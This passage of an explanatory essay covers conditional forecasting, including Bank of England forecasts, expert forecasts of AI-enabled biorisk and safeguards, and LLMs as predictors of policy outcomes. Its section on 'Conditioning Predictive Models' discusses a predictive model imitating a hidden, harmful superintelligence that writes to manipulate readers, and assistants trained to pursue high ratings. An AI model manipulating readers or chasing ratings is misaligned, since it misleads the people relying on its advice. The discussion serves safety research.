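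Successful policy also makes the effect of interest rates harder to estimate from historical data. If a bank learned *s* every year and offset it fully, inflation would stay near 2% while the interest rate moved up and down. A statistician studying those years would find no relation between the rate and inflation and might conclude that the rate had no effect, although in the example raising it by a point lowers inflation by a point.

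A forecast can also settle at the target because of the model's design. In COMPASS, the Bank of England's benchmark model, people's long-run inflation expectations are fixed at 2%. According to Bernanke, this creates a presumption that simulated inflation will eventually return to target. He reports that the Bank's staff had come to rely on the model much less, partly because its simulated economy tended to return to normal too quickly.

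### The 2024 review of the Bank of England

Bernanke wrote after the Bank's worst forecasting errors in decades. Its year-ahead inflation forecasts had a root mean squared error (a measure of the typical miss that gives large misses extra weight) of 0.64 percentage points from 2015 to 2019 and 4.60 points from the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. Five other central banks had errors between 3.07 and 5.01 points in the later period, so the Bank was in the middle of the group. Bernanke mainly blames global shocks, including a 520% rise in UK gas prices between the start of 2021 and August 2022. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) formally evaluates the Bank's inflation forecasts and concludes that they were still accurate relative to common benchmarks.

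These numbers are weak evidence of how well the Bank forecasts the effects of its own decisions, because the misses combine errors in the model with assumptions that turned out wrong, including the assumed path of rates. Bernanke suggests separating them by rerunning old forecasts with the actual values of the assumed variables. Suppose the Bank forecast 3% inflation and the result was 9%. If the same model would have forecast 7% given the true energy prices, the energy assumption accounts for four percentage points of the miss, and the model or the Committee's judgement accounts for the other two. The method can be used for interest rates too. It still relies on the model to estimate the effect of the true values, so an error in how the model treats energy prices would also distort the split.

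His main policy recommendation is that the Committee should regularly compare its central forecast with alternative scenarios. Some would show the likely effects of different interest rate paths, so that the Committee could compare its options. Others would show what a given policy would do if energy prices jumped, or if the Committee had misunderstood how the economy works. He wants the Bank to publish some of these scenarios and put less emphasis on the forecast that uses the market's path. He would also abolish the Bank's fan charts, which show the range of possible outcomes as coloured bands that widen with time.

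The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the Bernanke review on the day it came out. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform after Bernanke* reported that the Bank had promised to reconsider the role of the central projection and its use of scenarios, but that the form of the scenarios was unclear. Bernanke had warned that the Bank would need to improve its software and models first, because staff did many steps by hand that should be automated and had little capacity to produce alternative forecasts.

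The Bank has since begun to publish scenarios. Its May 2025 *Monetary Policy Report* included one in which uncertainty held back spending and another in which pressure on wages and prices lasted longer. Both changed assumptions about the economy rather than about what the Bank would do. They helped readers judge the risks, but comparing interest rate paths would come closer to showing why the Committee chose one over another. Under Bernanke's proposal, the Committee that sets interest rates would also choose which scenarios the public sees.

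## Forecasts of what safeguards and treatments will do

A central bank learns within three years how far inflation differed from its forecast, although it never sees what another interest rate would have done. Governments also want forecasts of how much AI safeguards would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but these are much harder to check because the catastrophe may not happen within a hundred years. Forecasts of randomised trials are easier to check, because a trial tries every option being compared and measures the results.

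### An epidemic in 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives conditional forecasts for AI safeguards. Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of whom had doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

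Each forecaster gave the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the forecast, assuming that AI had reached a given level of ability by early 2026. The institute wrote thirteen of these scenarios, and for two of them it also asked how safeguards would change the probability.

| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
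| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The model safeguards were measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a rule requiring companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary. The DNA safeguard was a law in major economies requiring companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders.

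Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. The institute later put a similar question to 77 forecasters, this time including outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

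When forecasts are spread this widely, the choice of average matters. Suppose five forecasters say 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Their median is 0.3% and their mean is about 1.3%, so a government that multiplied each by 100,000 deaths would expect 300 deaths a year using the median and 1,300 using the mean. The 5% forecast accounts for most of the mean, but the median would be the same if that forecaster had said 1% or 50%.

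### Why the forecasts stay untested

As with the two flood defences, policymakers can check only the forecast for the policy they adopt. Adopting the safeguards would also lower the risk of an epidemic, so a year without one wouldn't show that the forecasters had exaggerated.

Even the forecast for the option that is chosen is almost impossible to test. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%. A year with no epidemic has a probability of 0.997 under the first forecast and 0.985 under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.012. It would take nearly 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the first forecast by 20 to 1.

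According to TIME, the institute planned to question the same experts again to see whether their estimates of the risk had risen as they said they would. That is a useful test of whether people's conditional forecasts match how they later change their minds, but it can't show whether their original or their updated forecasts were accurate.

### When the condition came true early

The virology test scenario soon happened. In April 2025, researchers at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, working with the institute, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top-performing virologists. Most of the panel had not expected this until after 2030. TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict".

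The experts had only forecast the risk in a world where AI passed the test, and that forecast includes whatever else they would expect to be true in such a world. For example, an expert might think AI could pass early for either of two reasons. The risk would be 2% if AI had become useful in a laboratory, and would stay at 0.3% if the test was easier than it looked. An expert who gave the first reason a 70% chance would answer 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.3%, or about 1.5%. If later evidence cut that chance to 10%, the same expert would put the risk at about 0.5%, even though AI had passed the test.

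The question about safeguards was better protected against this problem, because its instructions were to hold AI's ability fixed and vary only the safeguards. The experts might still have understated how much the safeguards help if they reasoned, as traders would about Dynomight's climate treaty, that governments mostly pass safeguard laws after a scare.

### From a probability to a policy

Righetti (2025) converts forecasts like these into expected harm in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. His model covers attacks by one person or a very small group and multiplies six estimates, including how many people could make a virus, how many would try, and how many deaths would follow. He considers an AI that enables a further 10% of science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and also helps plan an attack. He estimates that, without new safeguards, this AI would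 raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, the amount that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, uses to define severe harm. Eleven reviewers who made their own estimates had a median of 8,000 deaths a year with the AI, an increase of 6,000, which comes to $50 billion at the same value per death. Righetti's 90% range for total deaths with the AI is 1,200 to 305,000. If a company promised to act once the expected harm passed $100 billion, its decision would depend on whose estimate it used.

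The forecasts can support some decisions despite this uncertainty. Forecasters in the institute's survey estimated that the safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. With at least 100,000 deaths in each epidemic, this would save at least 850 expected lives a year, worth about $7 billion at Righetti's value per death. Even if there were only a one in ten chance that AI ever reaches the assumed ability, and the forecasters overstated the reduction in risk tenfold, the safeguards would still be worth about $70 million a year. A government could therefore adopt a cheap safeguard without resolving the uncertainty, but would need more confidence in the forecasts to adopt an expensive one, such as a ban on publishing advanced models.

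Breaking the risk into parts also makes some of it testable. Righetti assumes that about 1% of science graduates could make a virus in a laboratory now and that 11% could with the AI's help. Researchers can run a trial to measure what people achieve in a laboratory with and without AI, but they can't check the chance of an epidemic.

### Choosing which questions to ask

The panel could only answer questions the institute had thought of. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to choose questions more systematically in *Conditional Trees*, using the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as their example. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each to name events that would greatly change their estimate of that risk. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows the probability of the final outcome after each one.

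The team turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how much it would shift their forecast of extinction. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer to a question.

A simple measure of how informative an event would be is the expected squared change in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. Event A has a 50% chance of happening, and would move the estimate to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't. The expected squared change is 0.05², or 0.0025. Event B would move the estimate to 60% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. Its expected squared change is about 0.001 × 0.5², or 0.00025. Event A is therefore about ten times as informative, even though B would change the forecast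 more if it happened.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on two forecasting platforms. The evidence is thin because it rests on eight people who spent at most a minute on each forecast. The most informative question, about an AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, reduced their uncertainty about extinction by only 6%.

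A question can be informative without being useful to a policymaker. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events in a tree to cause the outcome, and a good warning sign may be something nobody can control. One of the platform questions was about restrictions on the computing power available for AI, which a government could impose, but it resolved only 0.13% of the uncertainty. The superforecasters may have thought that restrictions were unlikely or would achieve little. They may also have thought that restrictions would reduce the danger but would be a sign that it was already high, in which case the two effects would partly cancel.

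A reader raised the same problem with another result. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if an AI system first did something alarming, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. The reader agreed that such an event would be a sign of dangerous AI, but said it might also frighten governments into acting and so lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event. It added that in a related study with many of the same participants, those most worried about AI forecast a lower risk if warning events first killed many people.

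*Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on the forecasting website Metaculus, lets anyone forecast four of the events and the probability of extinction given each. The series is due to close in 2100. Extinction means a population below 5,000, so if it happens, there may be no one able to score the forecasts.

### A trial of chatbots in the laboratory

The non-profit Active Site ran the kind of trial that Righetti's model needs. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from the summer of 2025, some without their biosecurity restrictions. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted three core tasks in molecular biology. Before the results were known, the institute asked its 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three.

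| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters had expected the AI models to help, but the models didn't. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, though none of the differences between the groups of forecasters was statistically significant. The ranking also depends on what the forecast is for. Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, but the virologists' answers imply the smallest proportional benefit from AI, which was closest to the actual result. A policymaker who wants to know what AI adds cares more about the difference between the success rates with and without AI than about the rates themselves.

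The trial was small, with about five successes in one group and four in the other. If the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people with language models would have succeeded, so the trial is strong evidence against that forecast. It doesn't rule out that the models raised the success rate from 5% to 10%.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again three months later. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues see as growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

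The new evidence had a modest effect partly because newer models might do better. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. They expected a repeat in 2026 to find only 7% succeeding with the models.

### How well experts foresee experiments

Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested experts on a much simpler task. Online workers earned points by pressing two keys in turn, and the researchers varied the workers' pay and encouragement. They told 208 academics the results of three versions and asked them to forecast the results of the other 15.

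The academics' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and were more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the experts were more accurate than non-experts about the amount of effort, but no better at ranking the treatments. A sizeable minority wrongly expected very low pay to reduce effort.

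Experts did much worse in Katherine Milkman's "megastudies", trials that test dozens of treatments at once. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of a gym chain. Impartial judges failed to predict which would work best. The most effective programme offered a small reward for returning to the gym after a missed workout.

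In a second megastudy, pharmacy customers in the United States received one of 22 text reminders about flu vaccination. The messages raised vaccination rates by an average of two percentage points. The most effective version told people twice, three days apart, that a vaccine was waiting for them, but neither experts nor laypeople predicted it would work best.

The difference between these results probably comes from the options being compared. In the key-pressing experiment, some versions paid well and others paid nothing, so the true effects were far apart. Reminders that differ only in wording have similar effects, so chance has more influence on which one scores highest in a trial. If the true effects of a set of messages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the trial measures each with a standard error of 0.5 points, even forecasts that matched every true effect would have a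 correlation of only 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the measured results.

An expert panel can therefore help remove poor ideas from a long list, but a government choosing among several similar programmes should run the trial if it can. The replication market tested only a few of its middle-ranked studies, chosen by lottery, whereas a megastudy tests every treatment, so it shows which forecasts were wrong.

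### Language models as forecasters of trials

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, so they were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. Some of the results might have been in its training data, so the researchers looked separately at the unpublished studies and found a correlation of 0.90.

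A high correlation across many experiments doesn't show that a model can choose the best treatment in any one of them. Suppose one study has treatments with effects of 10 and 11 points, and another has treatments with effects of 1 and 2 points. If a model predicts 11 and 10 for the first pair and 2 and 1 for the second, its predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with the results, but it picks the worse treatment both times. Someone who wants advice needs the ranking of treatments within a single study, which the experts failed to predict in Milkman's trials.

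Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) later extended the method to 319 experiments from the economics literature and reported 78% accuracy in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. Training data is a more serious worry with this sample, because a model is likely to have seen published experiments in training.

Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid this problem. The institute's ForecastBench continually asks language models such questions and compares their answers with those of superforecasters. In October 2025 the superforecasters had an average Brier penalty of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. The institute projected that the models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

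On that projection, the best AI systems are probably close to superforecasters by late 2026 on questions that resolve soon. The projection extends a straight line, and it is weak evidence of how well AI will make conditional forecasts of new policies, which resolve slowly or never. If AI matches skilled people, its main advantage will be price. The institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, so a policymaker could afford one for every option on a long list.

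### Whether anyone acts on the answers

Officials often ignore even the results of trials they have run themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos) followed 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had tested a change to a letter or message it was already sending. Forecasts, which are weaker evidence than trials, are unlikely to be acted on more often unless someone inside the organisation wants them.

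In 2026 a forecaster who had once ranked first on Manifold argued that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, should stop funding forecasting. The forecaster estimated that these donors had spent nearly $100 million on it, and considered it an enjoyable game that makes people feel useful. The forecaster said other grants had moved hens out of cages and families out of poverty, but knew of no important decision that was demonstrably better because of a forecast.

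The institute's chief executive replied that much of the influence was confidential, and that the institute's research had informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities and advice to senior US national security officials. The clearest public example was a funder's call for better tests of AI ability, which drew partly on forecasts that AI would soon master the existing tests. The chief executive also conceded that fitting conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs was still a major challenge.

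The critic's demand for evidence seems reasonable, and the reply only partly meets it. A funder can examine confidential cases, but outsiders can't, and citing a forecast or inviting the forecasters to a briefing doesn't show that the forecast changed anyone's decision. The call for better tests is a documented effect, but on research funding rather than a safeguard. Another participant, who works on a platform for forecasts of social science results, thought most organisations interested in forecasts would do nothing substantive with them. She knew of no randomised trial of the question and was working on one.

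## A language model asked to predict the world after an unlikely policy

A language model can forecast the effects of a policy that no government has tried, because the user only has to describe the policy and ask what happens next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes getting useful work from very capable models in this way. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of it from the internet. The proposal is to treat the trained model as a predictor of the world and steer it by describing situations, which the paper calls conditioning.

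Their main example is research on AI safety. A user would describe a world where skilled people had worked on a problem for years, and the model would predict what those people wrote. *The case for predictive models*, a 2024 post defending the approach, applies this method to policies. A person drafts plans that governments or AI companies could adopt, the model predicts the results, and the person judges them. The flood council did the same with its two schemes.

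### What a description implies

If we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to show that conditioning changes what a predictor should expect about the past as well as the future. Given a description, an ideal predictor takes every situation in which somebody could have written it, weights each by its probability, and forecasts what follows.

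The forecast depends on the information the model already has. Suppose the text says that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might predict that he went home to his family. A model whose training data showed that he grew up there might predict that there had been an earthquake.

A user can condition a language model only on things that could appear in its data. These include a newspaper report that a law has passed, but not the passing of the law itself, so the forecast has to allow for the report being false, fictional or misdated. When a reader questioned whether models work like this, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues replied that they don't expect to find this calculation literally inside a model, but use it to think about what a good predictor would do.

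Small changes to a description can greatly change what a model writes. When the researchers asked a version of GPT-3.5 to continue from the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is how most articles with that title would begin. When they added "ARC Technical Report", after a research centre that works on the problem, the model wrote that the report would present a full solution. The new title made a confident document more likely, but that doesn't show that its solution was any better.

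### A five-year pause

Suppose a user gives a predictive model a news report that all the leading AI companies have stopped training new models for five years, and asks what happens next. Here are some invented chances, before anyone sees the report, that such a text would arise in each of three ways:

| How the report came about | Chance beforehand | Share once the report exists |
|---|---|---|
| The companies stopped in ordinary circumstances | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
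| The companies stopped after a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 9.0% |
| Somebody wrote it as fiction or as a test | 1 in 100 | 90.1% |

Most of the weight falls on fiction. Among the real worlds, 10 in every 11, or about 91%, follow a catastrophe.

Now suppose the user wants to know how the pause would affect economic growth. Growth would be 2% without a pause and 1.5% with one. In the year after a catastrophe, it would be −2.5% without a pause and −3% with one. Leaving out the fiction, the model should forecast (1 × 1.5 + 10 × −3) / 11, or about −2.6%. This forecast mostly reflects growth after a catastrophe, so a government that compared it with 2% would conclude that a pause lowers growth by 4.6 points, when the true effect is half a point.

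The same effect distorts forecasts for routine policies only slightly. If the companies had a 1 in 20 chance of adopting some measure in ordinary circumstances, and the chance of a catastrophe followed by adoption were still 1 in 1,000, then 98% of the real worlds in which they adopted it would be ordinary ones. A central bank's model is also less reliable for policies outside past practice, but that is because people change their behaviour in response. The language model's forecast goes wrong before anyone has responded, because the description of the policy is itself evidence that something unusual has happened.

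Hubinger and colleagues think the fiction problem can be solved. A user could add reports from several days, analysis from other outlets, or signed statements from experts. Developers could also label each training document with its date and web address, so that a user could ask for an article from a particular newspaper. If such details made fiction a thousand times less likely, its share in the example would fall from 90% to about 1%. But the growth forecast would hardly improve, because catastrophes would still outnumber ordinary adoptions by ten to one. Adding "there had been no accident" would remove many of the catastrophes, but it would also make the described event rarer and leave more room for other odd explanations, such as a secret war scare.

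A report about a future policy must also carry a future date. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, and it often rejected those dated after 2022 although it had accepted the same text with an earlier date. Its answers were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100, and it accepted a story about snow in New York in July. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They suggested training models on documents in date order, so that the models always had to predict later text from earlier text, or using the date labels.

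A very unlikely description may also look like something a user typed in to get a prediction, and a model that predicts text might then continue it with more instructions. The researchers doubted that anyone could reliably disguise a prompt, and preferred to train models to answer as if the description were real even when it obviously isn't. They expected AI companies to solve this for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends its users' questions is useless.

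The paper leaves open whether models can tell real internet text from scenarios written for them, and how their answers differ when they can. Its tests used a model that was already old by 2026, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does in current systems.

### Text from another AI

The researchers worried most that a model might predict text written by another AI. If somebody mentioned an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990, two great human players had probably played it, but by 2022 a computer almost certainly had. As AI systems improve, better writing and research will also point towards an AI author. In one test, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by crediting "an AI writer". (The company had trained that version on people's feedback, and the researchers note that this may have made it more inclined to call itself an AI.)

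This becomes dangerous if the likely author is a very capable AI with harmful aims. A user who asked for a brilliant policy analysis might receive the model's best guess at what such a system would write to manipulate its readers. This could happen even if the model had no harmful aims of its own and was less capable than the system it was imitating.

The risk rises as the description becomes less likely. The researchers assume that a hidden, harmful superintelligence could make almost any report appear. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that one already exists and would make such a report appear.

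| Chance that the description came about honestly | Share of the forecast that describes the hidden AI's work |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |

The hidden AI therefore becomes the better explanation for any description that is less likely than the AI's existence.

One remedy is to describe worlds where powerful AI is unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing power, or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. The 2024 post suggests a worldwide moratorium on AI development, which is close to the five-year pause in the example. But these conditions apply to the future, so they cannot lower the chance that a harmful AI already exists. As the growth forecast showed, the model also predicts whatever usually accompanies a condition,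 so a model told that AI has just been banned is likely to assume there was a reason.

The researchers go through several other remedies and are frank about their limits:

- Accepting only answers in the form of proofs that a computer can check. They think this is unlikely to work, because hardly any useful answers can take that form. A policy forecast certainly can't.
- Removing AI-written text from the training data. Some would probably slip through, and a harmful AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.
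- Describing a world in which developers had built their AI systems safely. This is worth adding as a backstop, but the user has to know what a safe method looks like.
- Training only on older data, from a time when a hidden AI was less likely. This lowers the floor, but the model loses everything written since.
- Splitting a task into many short predictions. Each one needs a less unusual world, but the user can't feed one answer into the next, because a year's research appearing overnight is even stranger than the original description. Every extra prediction may also add to the risk.
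- Asking the model itself how to condition it. The user still needs some reason to trust that answer.
- Asking for no more than people could produce.

The last remedy is probably the most useful for policy forecasts, since a careful human analyst could write a valuable forecast. The researchers would try less and less likely descriptions until the answers stopped improving.

One related problem seemed to them impossible to solve by choosing a better description. A model might give weight to the possibility that its data come from a simulation, run by somebody who could change the results at will. Any description could also occur inside a simulation, so they thought the solution would have to come from changes in training and from tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

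These arguments are mostly theoretical. The GPT-3.5 article shows that a model can attribute its own text to an AI author, but it doesn't report a model imitating a hidden superintelligence. For someone who wants policy advice, the catastrophe in the growth example is a more immediate problem, because it requires only a model that has learned when governments usually act.

### Whether assistants are still predictors

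The language models most people now use are assistants, which companies train further after they learn to predict text. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. Hubinger and colleagues call it plausible but uncertain that the result is still a predictor, now predicting text under a fixed condition such as "a helpful expert wrote this". This training might instead produce a system that pursues high ratings, and then a careful description in the prompt would give no assurance about its answers.

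They point to one result in favour of the first view. If training includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, it approximates a Bayesian update, with the original model supplying the starting probabilities and the ratings the evidence. They also propose testing whether some prompt can get the original model to do everything the assistant does.

A critic replied under the 2024 post that the approach depends on the predictor theory holding "extremely strongly". The critic argued that it is hard to tell which condition a prompt has created, and that a user who tries different prompts until the answers look better has lost the supposed advantage of understanding that condition. The critic added that a useful assistant needs some information about being an AI, which conflicts with predicting a human author. The post's author mostly agreed about current systems, but expected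 the paper's problems to appear in more capable ones. The post also concedes that a model that predicts the real world may need extra training before it can predict hypothetical ones.

The critic is probably right that the theory fits assistants only loosely. An assistant that reads "suppose the companies stop training" will normally write an analysis rather than continue a news story, so the 90% weight on fiction matters much less. But the other error, taking an action as evidence about its causes, does not depend on the theory, as experiments on assistants show.

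### The price of cola

In the clearest experiment, from *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, last revised November 2025), Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini to answer as a grocery shopper. For each of 40 products, they varied only the price, from zero to twice the normal level. Before asking about purchases, they asked the model to fill in facts that the new price could not have changed, such as what the shopper had paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for the past price, the price of a competing product, and the number of days before the product expired.

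These links are realistic, since a shop that charges a lot for cola probably charges a lot for other drinks. But they distort a forecast of what a price rise would do. People in a survey of about 1,000 Americans bought less as the price rose, whereas the model's simulated purchases first rose and then fell.

Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to ambiguous prompts. "The product is priced at $5" can mean that somebody set the price to $5 or that the price happens to be $5. These meanings have different correct answers, so improving the model can't fix the prompt. They expect models to lean towards the second meaning because most training text comes from ordinary life, not experiments.

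Telling the models that the price came from a random draw, and giving its range, improved predictions for every GPT model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. The average error in the predicted chance of a purchase fell by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini it fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still much too large for setting prices. Training the same model on people's choices in the survey's other product categories reduced the error to 13 points, and mentioning the random draw in both training and testing reduced it to 11.

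Adding detail to the prompt had mixed results. Describing the shopper's age, income and education improved the predictions. When Gui and Toubia increased the number of facts about each person from 14 to 30 in a further test, the error fell at first and then rose again. When they fixed the price of a rival drink, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, so a fact in the prompt can affect the simulated choice more than the same fact would affect a choice in a shop.

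*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the same pattern in psychology, where models treat a change in an experiment as a request to describe a plausible scenario and fill in the other details to match. A policy question leaves a model even more to fill in. A price rise suggests an expensive shop, while a five-year pause suggests a frightened government, a recent accident and an angry public.

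### "If" in other experiments

Models do better when the question leaves nothing to fill in. In a small test for *Causes in neuron diagrams* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 20 of 25 questions about what would have happened in simple diagrams of events causing other events. It apparently changed one event and left all the earlier ones as they were, which is the interventional reading. Unlike any policy question, however, the diagrams showed every cause.

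Some of the apparent skill may also come from recalling familiar facts. *Caliper* (2026) put causal questions to five models in two versions, to separate reliance on familiar words from a grasp of the problem's structure. On questions of the form "does X cause Y?", average accuracy was 72% in one version and 61% in the other. On simple questions about observed frequencies, it was about 50% in both. The paper suggests that models recall claims such as "smoking causes cancer" from their training text. Nobody has recorded the effects of a five-year pause, so a model has nothing similar to recall.

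High scores on such tests can also mislead. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that a simple baseline with no language model scored 86.8% on a set of automatically generated causal questions, and 96.8% on those about the average effect of a treatment. A program can evidently score well by picking up patterns in how the questions are generated.

False premises cause further trouble because, according to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), models see only what actually happened during training and so have no direct data on how the answer changes when somebody alters a premise. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes the broader claim, which seems too strong, that a model trained on passively collected text learns P(Y | X) and not P(Y | do(X)). Such text includes reports of randomised trials and explanations of how things work, and Gui and Toubia's models moved towards the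 right answer when the prompt mentioned randomisation. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* also grants that its preferred alternative, a system that takes actions as a separate input, can learn false causes from passive data too.

A model can also be right about causes and still predict the wrong outcome. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model's answers about interventions aren't guaranteed to be correct if its estimates of how often things occur are inaccurate. In the growth example, a model that estimated the effect of a pause perfectly would still need an accurate estimate of the likely growth without one.

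### Choosing the words

When we type a question, we intervene only on the model. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that a model's output has the same distribution whether we observe a prompt or choose it ourselves. This result does not establish whether the answer treats the policy as chosen. We have to specify that in the question, because common wordings differ in meaning.

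| Wording | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Given that the companies announced a five-year pause" | What to expect on learning of the announcement | How much of it the pause caused |
| "Suppose we decide on a five-year pause" | Usually the effect of deciding | Who "we" are, and what made us decide |
| "Impose a five-year pause and hold all else fixed" | The effect of the pause alone | What "all else" includes |
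| "A lottery chose a five-year pause from ten policies" | The effect of the pause, cut off from its usual causes | Why anyone would hold the lottery |

The first wording suits a journalist or an investor who has just heard the news, but not a government choosing what to do. In the example, a forecast of −2.6% growth would be a good answer to that question.

"Suppose we decide to" sounds like a decision-maker's question, but a reader who doesn't know the speaker would still wonder what prompted the decision. The user can help by giving the reasons. A minister could say that no accident has happened, that the proposal came from a parliamentary committee, and that the government has no secret information about the risks, though this only works if the account is complete. Hanson likewise recommends giving forecasters in decision markets whatever the decider knows.

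"Hold all else fixed" is the closest of these wordings to describing an intervention, but taken literally it also holds the policy's consequences fixed. Suppose the half-point loss of growth from a pause consists of 0.2 points from lost AI services and 0.3 points from lower investment in data centres. A model that held investment fixed would forecast a loss of only 0.2 points. The user wants to hold fixed what comes before the decision and let everything after it change. A clearer wording would be "Everything up to today is as it is now. The pause starts tomorrow. Let all its consequences follow."

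The lottery prompt imitates the one that worked for groceries. Shops and researchers often vary prices at random, so the grocery prompt described something ordinary, but governments don't choose AI policy by lottery. A report that one had done so would be strange, which would make the model more likely to treat the prompt as fiction or a test. Hubinger and colleagues similarly point out that lucky random draws are more common in simulations than in life.

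"If we had paused in 2023, where would we be now?" is a different kind of question. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) separates questions about the effect of an action from questions about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently in the past. To answer the question about 2023, a model has to keep what really happened since then, except where the pause would have changed it. A good forecast for a new pause doesn't answer that question, because much of what happened after 2023 is already known.

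Users can check how a model has interpreted their question by copying Gui and Toubia's first step and asking about the past. Under each wording, they would ask how likely it is that a serious AI accident happened in the year before the decision. If the answer is 2% without the pause and 60% with it, the model has treated the pause as evidence of an accident, and its forecast will include the accident's effects. If the answers match, this error is less likely, though others may remain. The check takes almost no effort and doesn't require waiting for the outcome.

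Rewording the question cannot make up for a policy that is not fully specified. Companies might pause training because of a treaty, a law in one country or a private agreement, and each would affect secret training, foreign competitors and investors differently. If the user asks only for "the effect of a pause", the model will assume one of these causes, probably the one its data make most likely. The user has to specify the cause, and may find that it matters more than the pause itself.

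No wording can make the forecast for a rejected policy testable either. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts that are correct under the conditions that come about from forecasts that would also have been correct under the others. Events can test only the first kind of correctness. The flood council's wall was not built, so nobody can check the forecast of what would have happened with it.

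## An AI adviser that rates a list of options

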